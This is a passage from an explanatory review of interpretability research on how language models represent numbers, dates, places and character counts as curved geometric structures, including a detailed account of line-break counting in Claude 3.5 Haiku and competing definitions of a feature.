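An exponential kernel also creates a mathematical conflict, because similarity falls in proportion to distance rather than to its square. Halving a step then shortens the gap between embeddings only by a factor of about 1.4, so the measured length of the curve keeps growing as the steps get finer. The fast waves cause this growth. An embedding that keeps only the slow waves traces a smooth curve, and on a loop the length of that curve is proportional to time. Modell and colleagues usually had to reduce text embeddings to a few principal components before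 distances matched any simple scale.

The two accounts also explain the bending differently. Modell and colleagues propose that it is useful, because a curve that occupies more directions lets the next layer compute more functions of the quantity with a weighted sum. For instance, the curve needs extra directions for the next layer to read the square and cube of a year as well as the year itself. Word embeddings have no next layer and still bend in the predicted way, so usefulness can't be the whole reason. A language model might learn the curve from word statistics and then use it.

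### From word embeddings to language models

All of the proofs concern word embeddings. Extending them to language models relies on the resemblance between the predicted and measured shapes, and context can change those shapes. The clearest example is "May", which is usually a verb. This pulls its static vector away from the other months, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they computed the principal components. In Gemma, "May" was also out of place when it was the whole prompt. When "The month of the year is" came before it, "May" moved into its place on the circle over the layers.

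The way a year is split into tokens also affects its activations. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have more similar activations than their distance in time would suggest. The activations contain this repeating pattern as well as the timeline, and the pattern may be related to the digit circles that Levy and Geva found.

Even for word embeddings, the theory makes the simplifying assumption that the table has no negative eigenvalues. About half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption leads to the same waves. Their fitted kernel usually gets the overall size of the curve wrong, but it does better on the waves' relative sizes and wavelengths.

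### Linear access without a linear feature

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model represents features linearly from the claim that its later layers can access them linearly. The linear representation hypothesis usually combines the two. The paper leaves open when the second can hold without the first, and the wave codes are one case where it does. For years on an arch, a single sine wave may give a probe an R² of 0.95, but the probe has to combine several waves to get a direction that increases by the same amount each year.

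The probe's direction for the year is one of many that can be made from the same waves. Other weights give the square of the year, or a bump that is high in the 1960s and low elsewhere. That would explain why Modell could read so many functions of the date from Llama-2-7B. It would also explain why the functions for single decades had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.44, far below the year's score, since a narrow bump needs the small, fast waves. Modell's finding that the function that can be read best is almost exactly the year is weak evidence for a straight axis, because the slowest wave on an open range is hard to tell from a straight line.

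Principal component analysis produces waves from almost any data in which similarity falls with distance, so finding waves in a model's embeddings doesn't show that its real features are sine waves. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) describes the same effect in genetics. Neighbouring populations have similar genes, which creates periodic patterns on maps of principal components, and these patterns obscure the traces of particular migrations. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) gives a similar warning about recordings from the brain. The embeddings do lie on a curve, but axes other than the waves could describe it equally well.

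In the reverse regression for an open range with $\sigma = 1$, a linear function of the coordinate predicts 43% of the variance in the embeddings, although a probe that uses all the waves recovers the coordinate perfectly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* proves that no single quantity can linearly predict a larger share of the variance than the leading principal component explains, which is 45% here. The coordinate is close to this limit, so the low score comes from the bending rather than from unrelated information in the embeddings.

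Another check is whether a probe still works on a distant part of the range, since one direction would work across the whole range if the axis were straight. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) fitted probes to a language model's activations at points along a curve that follows the mean of a normal distribution from 300 to 700. A probe for 350 could be made by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. But a probe fitted at one point worked only nearby, and its performance fell with distance at the same rate as the similarity between activations.

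## How one model counts the characters in a line

A linear probe can read a quantity from a curved representation, but its score doesn't show how the model computes with that representation. Gurnee and colleagues give the fullest account of such a computation in their study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic. They traced how the model counts the characters in a line, from the lengths of single tokens to the prediction that the line should end.

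### Aluminum or tin

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and each line ends before the first word that would exceed it. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to combine the number of characters in the line so far, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, because the model receives each token as an arbitrary number.

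In the main example, the text has a limit of 50 characters per line and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters. The word "aluminum" and the space before it would bring it to 51, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46 characters, and the model predicts it. The text never states the limit. Its first line has 49 characters and the next word is "the", so a reader could infer only that the limit is between 49 and 52.

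For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A twisting curve

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, almost the same score as for the half circle in the artificial example. Here too, the counts lie along a curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the 150 averages. Six components hold 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages form roughly a corkscrew, and in the next three, a more complicated twist. The curve also ripples, as one would expect from the wave theory. The vectors for distant counts point partly in opposite directions,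 and those for still more distant counts partly line up again.

Averaging removes a lot of noise. When Gurnee and colleagues trained a classifier to pick one of the 150 counts from a single token's activation, it was typically off by about 5 characters, so the model's estimate at any one token is evidently approximate.

### How attention heads build the curve

Attention heads, which move information between tokens, do most of the counting. A head computes a query vector from the current token's activation and a key vector from the activation of each token so far. The larger the dot product of the query and a token's key, the more the head attends to that token, meaning it copies more information from it.

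The model's input vectors encode the length of each token. Five attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) turn these lengths into a rough count of the characters in the line. Each head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then to the most recent tokens. One of them attends to the break for about four tokens, and its output then corresponds to a count of 5 to 20 characters. After about eight tokens, it no longer attends to the break, and its output corresponds to about 40 characters, or eight tokens of average length. This estimate is lower if the recent tokens are short and higher if they are long.

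The other heads make the switch at different points in the line. Each head's output lies close to a straight line in the leading components, and only their sum forms the curve. Heads in the next layer refine this estimate. The five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues left the layers' neurons out of this analysis because the heads affect the count about four times as much.

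### Matching the count against the width

The model represents the width of a line at the line break that ends it, on a curve much like the one for the character count. To detect the approaching edge, it has to compare points on the two curves. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this and called them boundary heads.

In the residual stream, the vector for a character count is most similar to the vector for the same line width, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key weights rotate the count and width curves into alignment, bringing the cosine similarity close to 1. They also shift one curve along the other, so that each count matches a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the earlier line break when the current line is a few characters short of the edge. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no alignment.

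A single circle is enough to show why this works for any width. Put the count $i$ at an angle of $2\pi i/T$, put the width $w$ at an angle of $2\pi w/T$, and let the head turn the count forward by $\epsilon$ characters. The dot product of the two points is then

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i+\epsilon-w)}{T}$$

The dot product depends only on the difference between the count and the width, and it is largest when the line is $\epsilon$ characters short of the edge. With one circle, it changes little near that peak. If $T$ is 150, being 5 characters away from the peak lowers the dot product by only 2%. Three circles of equal size that go round once, twice and three times over the same range would lower it by 10%, and they would occupy six directions. The real curve isn't exactly a set of circles, partly because it stretches at higher counts, but the sine and cosine waves that make up such circles explain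 at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

A single boundary head isn't enough to measure the distance to the edge. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, so their outputs change most over other parts of the range. The sum of the three outputs traces an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters remaining, and two components account for 92% of its variance.

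### Why not one dimension, or 150?

If the count and the width each lie on a curve in two or more dimensions, a rotation can make their dot product peak where the two match. If the model instead stored each number along a single direction, a head's query and key weights could align the two directions, but the dot product would multiply the numbers. A count of 42 would give 2,100 with a width of 50 and 3,360 with a width of 80, so the head would attend more strongly to the line break when the edge was further away. Adding a constant to either number wouldn't create a peak where the two match.

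Gurnee and colleagues' other argument concerns resolution. On a straight scale, neighbouring counts such as 42 and 43 must be a minimum distance apart to remain distinct despite noise, so the activation for 150 would have to extend about 150 times as far as the one for 1. Such large values are a problem because a transformer rescales activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. After rescaling, only differences in angle remain, and the points on a straight scale all fall within an angle of less than 180 degrees. On a curve that winds through several dimensions, the activations for all counts can have similar lengths and still be well separated from their neighbours.

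At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own perpendicular direction. This would use 150 dimensions for one number, and all counts would be equally far apart. Mistaking 42 for 47 would then be as serious as mistaking it for 142, which is a poor design for a model whose estimates are typically off by about 5.

Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions to see what shape a compromise would take. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve like the one in the model. The number of characters remaining also fits the argument, since it covers a smaller range and needs only two dimensions. This evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers didn't train a model that had to keep its count in one dimension and check whether it failed.

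### One plane for the decision

Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining in the line with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the layers and averaged them for each value of each quantity, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in almost perpendicular subspaces and curved only moderately.

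If the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word lay along the same direction, the activation would contain only their sum. Having 8 characters left and a 4-character word would look the same as having 4 left and an 8-character word, although only the first word fits. With separate directions, a single plane can divide the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Any two different directions would allow this in principle, but right angles also keep the two quantities from interfering with each other.

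The plane that Gurnee and colleagues got from the averages had an AUC of 0.91 on real text. This means that a random position where a line break is due has a 91% chance of scoring higher than a random position where one isn't. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and some from the model's wrong predictions of the next word.

The plane is only part of the mechanism. Many words consist of several tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell how the model handles the length of these words. They also didn't study how it combines the widths of several earlier lines into one limit.

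### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations' components within it at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size.

They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" example. They took the average activation for 42 characters, $\mu_{42}$, and the average for some other count $c$, and changed the activation $a$ to

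$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. A similar replacement in the subspace for characters remaining also worked.

These interventions are good evidence that the subspace carries the count the model uses, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of the curve, for the same reason that the temperature steering described earlier was. The evidence that the shape matters comes mainly from the boundary heads, whose weights align the two curves along their whole length.

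Gurnee and colleagues also used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt it by changing the text. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a passage in files that list changes to code. Inserting it into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols or delimiters. The more a string diverted the heads' attention, the more it tended to lower the probability of a line break, which was 0.79 in the original text.

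### Ten atoms for one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the count using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million atoms. At the word "called" in the example, two of the active atoms responded to position in the line, one to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. The researchers searched for more atoms like these and found ten, with overlapping ranges that get wider as the count rises. Dictionaries of other sizes gave similar ranges.

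At most counts, two of the ten atoms are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from these ten atoms alone, the averages closely followed the original curve for all 150 counts, with slight kinks near the atoms. They conclude that the atoms and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. We can also describe a boundary head in two ways, as a rotation of one curve against another or as a table of weights connecting atoms for the count with atoms for the width.

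The description in terms of atoms splits a simple operation into many pieces, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". If the width also had ten atoms, describing one boundary head would take 100 weights instead of one rotation. The geometric description is simpler, but researchers need to know which quantity to look for, and finding the geometry takes a lot of work.

In their own project, for example, the researchers began with probes and interventions but made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They also hadn't expected the model to represent the width only at line breaks. The dictionary showed them which quantities to look for, although dozens of its atoms seemed only vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on rewrapped text.

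The two descriptions are equivalent only up to the reconstruction error, and only for activations that the model produces. The ten strengths can vary independently, so the atoms could also describe an activation for 10 and 120 characters at once, which is not on the curve. The rebuilt curve also has kinks because of where the atoms lie, while a smooth curve has none.

### Attempts to find the curve in open models

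Because Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the character count at each layer. The table gives the layer with the highest R² and the share of variance in the average activations that three principal components account for at that layer.

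| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12% to 20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The stronger models have smooth curves ordered by count. But the best layer was never one of the first two, while the probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku already did very well in those layers. Three components usually held almost all the variance, and the next three showed a less regular pattern than in Claude. The probe's score is a poor guide to behaviour. Pythia-160M has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410M but predicts far fewer line breaks. The largest GPT-2 did much worse than the smaller Pythia-410M, so size alone does not explain the results. Sinii and Balagansky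 suspect that the training data made the difference.

The test text may explain some of the disagreement about layers. When every line is 150 characters wide, the count and the number of characters remaining add up to about 150, so a probe for one can work by reading the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the number of characters remaining only after computing the count. If the open models do the same, the accuracy of a count probe fitted to such text could peak at a later layer than the one where the model computes the count.

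*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied the curve in Llama-3.1-8B, also with probes fitted to 150-character lines. At layer 5, three components accounted for 97% of the variance in the averages, which formed a corkscrew. Removing those components raised the average error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. Removing the three directions found with the probes also made little difference at widths up to 150, so the directions best for reading a quantity needn't be the ones along which the model stores most of it.

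They then trained a few added weights to move the probes' readings onto a perfect corkscrew, without penalizing wrong predictions. On widths up to 300, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct output. But copying only the improved readings into the original model only reduced the error to 12.9, so most of the benefit must have come from other changes in the activations.

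The corkscrew was also only slightly better than a simpler target, training the model so that a single probe returned the right count, which gave an error of 7.9. This is weak evidence that the exact shape matters for accuracy. The resolution argument could still hold, because the simpler training controlled only one direction and the representation could stay curved in the others.

### How the curve forms in training

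In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at ICML in 2026, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width. The network improved abruptly, and the curve representing the character count emerged at the same time. Removing the subspace for the count had no effect early in training, but it damaged the line-break predictions more and more as the curve approached its final shape.

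The abrupt change looked like an escape from a saddle point, where the error is nearly flat in most directions but decreases in a few. The attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the error surface briefly curved downwards along one of them. Smaller initial weights slowed the transition.

The timing is evidence that the curve is useful for the task and not just a by-product of it. But a network given only one line width doesn't need to compare the count with anything that varies. The experiment therefore addresses how the count forms, but not how a model learns to rotate one curve against another.

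### Other counting tasks and other quantities

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) provide the best evidence that the mechanism extends beyond line breaks. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given length and final word. Three heads in layer 18 attended to the requested length, each most strongly at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output grew as the sentence neared its end.

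The same heads work when the text only implies a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length and tracked where it predicted a third string would end. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model usually predicted that the third would end at about the shorter length. The keys for the target length and the queries for the current position lay on matching rippled curves, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In two of the three heads, keys and queries matched best when the current position equalled the target length. In the third head, the best match was somewhat off from that point.

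They also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. They found such places near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and cells in text tables. They picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the range of tasks that depend on these heads is less certain than the mechanism. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the original study.

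All of these tasks involve counting towards a target, which is easier for both the model and the researcher because the model can compute a character count from the text in front of it, and the researcher can produce any amount of text with known counts. A city's latitude or a song's release year, by contrast, has to come from what the model learned in training. None of the studies of places and dates described earlier traced in this much detail how attention heads compare two values. The argument for extra dimensions may also apply less strongly to places and dates, since predicting ordinary text seldom requires a model to tell one degree of latitude from the next.

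## What makes a set of directions one feature

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count, a single number, as a position on a curve that spans six directions, and a dictionary covers that curve with ten atoms. This counts as one feature, six or ten, depending on the definition of a feature. Researchers use at least four definitions, which give different answers for places, years and weekdays.

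### One direction with a strength

The simplest definition of a feature is one direction in activation space, whose strength measures how much of a property is present. Elhage and colleagues stated the linear representation hypothesis this way in 2022. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) builds a formal theory on this hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents any text as a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$, each with a non-negative strength, and that the sum always determines the strengths.

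If the texts combine features in enough different ways, the list is provably unique in a strong sense. No other list of this kind can describe the same representations exactly with fewer directions per text, and a shorter list would need at least twice as many directions for some texts.

The proof doesn't show that such a list exists. To test whether it does, Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text embedding models. If the list exists, small dictionaries should contain its most common directions, and larger ones should contain them too. About 70% of the atoms in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 atoms had a match in every larger dictionary. Many atoms are therefore not just a result of the dictionary size chosen, though a stable atom may be only part of a feature.

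"One direction" is also ambiguous, because a model can store a feature along one direction and a later layer can read it along another. Suppose a model stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (1, 0.1), less than 6° apart. To read the first without interference from the second, a later layer needs the weights (1, −10), which have a length of about 10 and point 84° away from the first feature's direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the storing and reading directions can be almost perpendicular in general, but must nearly coincide if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

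### Features that cannot be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to have several dimensions. They define a feature as any function that assigns a list of $d$ numbers to some of the model's inputs, and they call it active on those inputs. This would let a researcher bundle unrelated properties into one feature, so they add a test. Rotate and shift the feature $\mathbf{f}$ in any way, then cut its list of numbers into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and cut satisfies at least one of these conditions:

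$$\text{separable:}\quad p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$$

$$\text{mixture:}\quad p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}), \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

In the separable case, the two parts are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example. In a mixture, $\mathbf{b}$ is exactly zero for a share $w$ of the inputs, and the $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$ on the right describes the remaining inputs, which must not overlap with the first group. Their example of a mixture is a code with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

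Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes with two indices:

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = \min I(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{b}), \qquad M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f}) = \max\ \mathbb{P}\big(|u| < \epsilon\,u_{\mathrm{rms}}\big)$$

The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information between a feature's two parts over all rotations, measured as the number of bits that one part provides about the other. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that any choice of direction and constant can put in the narrow band $|u| < \epsilon\,u_{\mathrm{rms}}$. Here $u$ is a point's position along the direction, shifted by the constant, $u_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is the root mean square of $u$ over all points, and $\epsilon$ is set to 0.1. A feature that is hard to split has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

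### Circles for weekdays, months and years

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder atoms by cosine similarity, since atoms that cover one multi-dimensional feature should point in similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, plotted the principal components and computed both indices.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and inspected about half the groups. Three showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Ranked by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$, these groups came 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Another way of combining the indices put the months 105th. The indices are therefore useful for narrowing a search, but they don't single out the circles that people recognise.

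In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups and found circles for days and months, but no other clear cases. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the method missed them. On the Mistral circles, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

### Moving a day around its circle

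A circle in the activations may have no effect on the output, so Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, although it has circles for both weekdays and months.

The intervention used a linear probe, fitted to activations at the token for the starting day, that maps each day to a point on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, it moved the activation's position on the circle to Thursday's point and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model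 copies the day to the last token.

At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the circle from the dictionary worked nearly as well as the one from the probe. The new answer outscored the original by an average of 2.01 with the dictionary's circle and 2.58 with the probe's. When the researchers used the same two circles at layer 6, only the dictionary's worked. The new answer led by an average of 2.32 with that circle but trailed by 0.03 with the probe's.

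The plane of the circle is evidently enough for the model to identify the day. But averaging the rest of the activation removed any other information that the model normally uses, so the experiment can't show that the model relies on the circle alone. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, editing a subspace can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason, by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.

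Engels and colleagues also moved the point to many other angles and distances from the centre, and recorded which day scored highest. The highest-scoring day depended mainly on the angle. It is always one of seven, even if the position changes smoothly, so this result doesn't show that the circle is continuous.

### A manifold with its scalings

Chris Olah's note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* was partly a response to these circles. Because Olah requires only that features add together and grow stronger by scaling, a feature can be a whole manifold. Each point on it defines a ray from the origin, moving along a ray changes how strongly the feature is present, and turning towards another ray changes its value. Modell and colleagues write the same idea as

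$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\,v_f(x)$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is the representation of the input $x$, $\rho_f$ is the strength with which feature $f$ is present, and $v_f$ is a vector of length 1 whose direction gives the feature's value.

If a model represents age as a single direction multiplied by the age, it can't separate the age from the intensity of the representation. Age 80 at half intensity would produce the same activation as age 40 at full intensity. A second direction that is active whenever the text mentions an age would solve this, because the ratio of the activations along the two directions would give the age. So a model needs at least two directions to represent a value and its intensity independently, even if the values lie on a straight line.

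A researcher who cares about only one value can treat the ray for that value as an ordinary one-dimensional feature. But a continuous manifold has infinitely many rays, and none of them is special. Olah therefore asked what distinguishes a manifold from a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together, and tentatively suggested that the answer is continuity. If a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single multi-dimensional feature.

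Modell and colleagues' definition, a set of values with distances between them, doesn't require continuity, so seven separate points can be one feature.

### What later layers read

A researcher can apply all of these definitions without looking at what the model does next. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that ignoring this is a mistake. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but processes them as if they were unrelated. A researcher who studies the activations will find the curve, although the network doesn't use it.

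In an appendix, Engels and colleagues give a definition that does depend on the computation. For a chosen set of prompts, they look for the smallest subspace that determines the model's answer, so that copying its contents from one prompt to another always copies the answer too. The subspace is reducible if the remaining layers can process two perpendicular parts of it separately, and adding the results gives the same answer. They preferred the statistical definition because the one in the appendix applies only to the chosen prompts and can't support an open-ended search.

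The dependence on prompts matters because a model may read the same quantity in different ways for different tasks. Feucht and colleagues searched for subspaces of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token of a question about weekdays, the best subspace for the starting day had eight dimensions, the largest size they tried, whereas a circle needs only two. The model answers by ordinary addition, so the feature for this task is a representation of number that it also uses for months, hours and written sums.

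This is consistent with the earlier intervention result, because moving the starting day around its circle changes which number the model then uses. The circle may also matter for other tasks, such as judging which days are close together.

### Latitude and longitude

Suppose a model stores the positions of four invented cities in a plane, with one city at each corner of a square. The table gives their positions along north and east axes, then along the same axes turned by 37°.

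| City | North | East | Turned north axis | Turned east axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 0 | 10 | −6 | 8 |
| Cedar | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Damson | 10 | 10 | 2 | 14 |

If the four cities are equally common, latitude and longitude are independent. An eastern city is equally likely to be at either latitude, so the plane is separable into two features.

Now suppose the northeastern corner is sea and Damson doesn't exist. Any city in the east must then be in the south, and knowing one coordinate gives 0.25 bits of information about the other. No rotation makes the coordinates independent, because three equally common points that don't lie on a line can't form a product of two independent coordinates. Latitude and longitude are now inseparable, although the model stores the other three cities as before.

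Real land is uneven in the same way. At 45° north, a place could be in North America, Europe or Asia, whereas nearly all the land at 45° south is in Chile, Argentina or New Zealand. Engels and colleagues' own example of a separable feature therefore probably fails their definition. Whether it passes may also depend on which places a researcher samples, so statistical dependence is a poor guide to whether the model treats two coordinates as a unit.

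A linear probe can't identify the axes either. The turned east axis in the table is 0.8 times east plus 0.6 times north, so combining the weights of the two original probes in the same proportions gives a probe for it. For ridge probes with the same penalty, this is exactly the probe that training on the turned axis would give, and the total squared error over both axes stays the same after any rotation. The high scores for latitude and longitude in Llama-2 are equally compatible with a model whose axes run in other directions or that has no preferred axes.

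The two named axes are thus a human choice within a plane that the activations determine. Every pair of axes in the example spans this same plane. If the activations stored only the distance north, no choice of axes would recover the distance east. In a real model, the map probably bends into further directions, as the wave theory predicts, and the same argument then applies to the larger subspace.

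Later computation could still rely on particular axes. A question about the length of the day in June depends on latitude, one about time zones depends mostly on longitude, and one about distance depends on both. Interventions on place representations have not yet shown which coordinate, if either, a language model uses separately.

### The year

A year has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its embedding dimension depends on how the model stores it. Engels and colleagues plotted two components of the years in GPT-2, and the result looked like a circle. Modell and colleagues plotted three components and found that the curve also varied along the third.

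Their statistical definition counts the directions that a feature occupies, not the numbers needed to specify its value. If a model represents years as points on a half circle, the year determines both coordinates, so they depend on each other completely. No rotation makes them independent, and no straight line contains much of the curve, so the year is an irreducible two-dimensional feature. If the points lay on a straight line, it would be one-dimensional. Unlike the dependence between latitude and longitude, the dependence between the half circle's coordinates comes from how the model represents years and holds for almost any sample of years.

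If a feature is a single direction, a curved timeline needs several features, and the choice among them is as arbitrary as the choice of axes on a map. Treating the whole curve as one feature avoids that choice. The best evidence for doing so comes from a study of ages rather than calendar years. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as how old Bob is if Alice is 7 and Bob is 5 years older. They fitted one curve through the model's average activations for each answer and another through its average output probabilities.

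Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.999. Using straight-line distances between the activations instead lowered the correlation to 0.36. Moving an activation along the curve shifted the probability through neighbouring ages in order, while moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between distant ages. But these activations came from layer 28 of 32, close to the output, so the curve may describe the answer the model is about to give more than the quantity it computes with.

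### The weekday

Wurgaft and colleagues got similar results for weekdays, and Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day's activation towards the day before or after. Both results suggested a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B.

A smooth curve can pass through almost any set of points, so fitting one is weak evidence that the points form a single feature. The order of the points is more informative. Seven points can be joined into a closed loop in 360 different orders, and the shortest loop through the average activations for the days of the week follows the calendar. However, the parts of the curve between the days come entirely from the fitting. Averages can also hide how individual activations are spread. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*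 (2026) notes that averages can lie close to a line even if individual tokens do not.

When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, as in the earlier study, the change was smoother. The later layers were least sensitive to small changes in seven regions, each centred on a day. This pattern suggests seven separate states, but part of it came from the scores of the weekday words, and low sensitivity may not always mark the activations a model normally produces.

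Their tests of whether positions between the days represent times of day are more direct. Adding a clock time shifted a day's position on the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction for early and late, outside the plane of the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

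Uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. At even odds, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain. This fits Olah's account of intensity as scaling, but the same experiments are evidence against the continuity that would make the ring one feature.

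In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues put all seven days into each passage and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, leaving seven clear clusters. The surrounding text had mostly shifted all the days together rather than rotating them around the ring.

The exact definition of a mixture also has a problem with seven separate points. If $\mathbf{b}$ is the distance from a line through any two of them, it is zero for two sevenths of the inputs and nonzero for the rest, so the formula classifies the weekdays as a mixture. The same is true of any finite set of points. The softened index does little to fix this. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, it is 0.29 for seven evenly spaced points and 0.22 for an evenly filled ring.

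Comparing several candidate shapes is safer than fitting only one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compared shapes for several kinds of information about time and found circles, lines and clusters, which changed shape with the context. Gupta and colleagues studied only the seven weekdays, so a quantity with finer gradations could still turn out to be continuous.

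The table applies each definition to the three cases.

| Definition of a feature | Latitude with longitude | Year | Weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction with a strength | Two, along axes that people chose | One if the code is straight, several if it bends | Seven, one per day |
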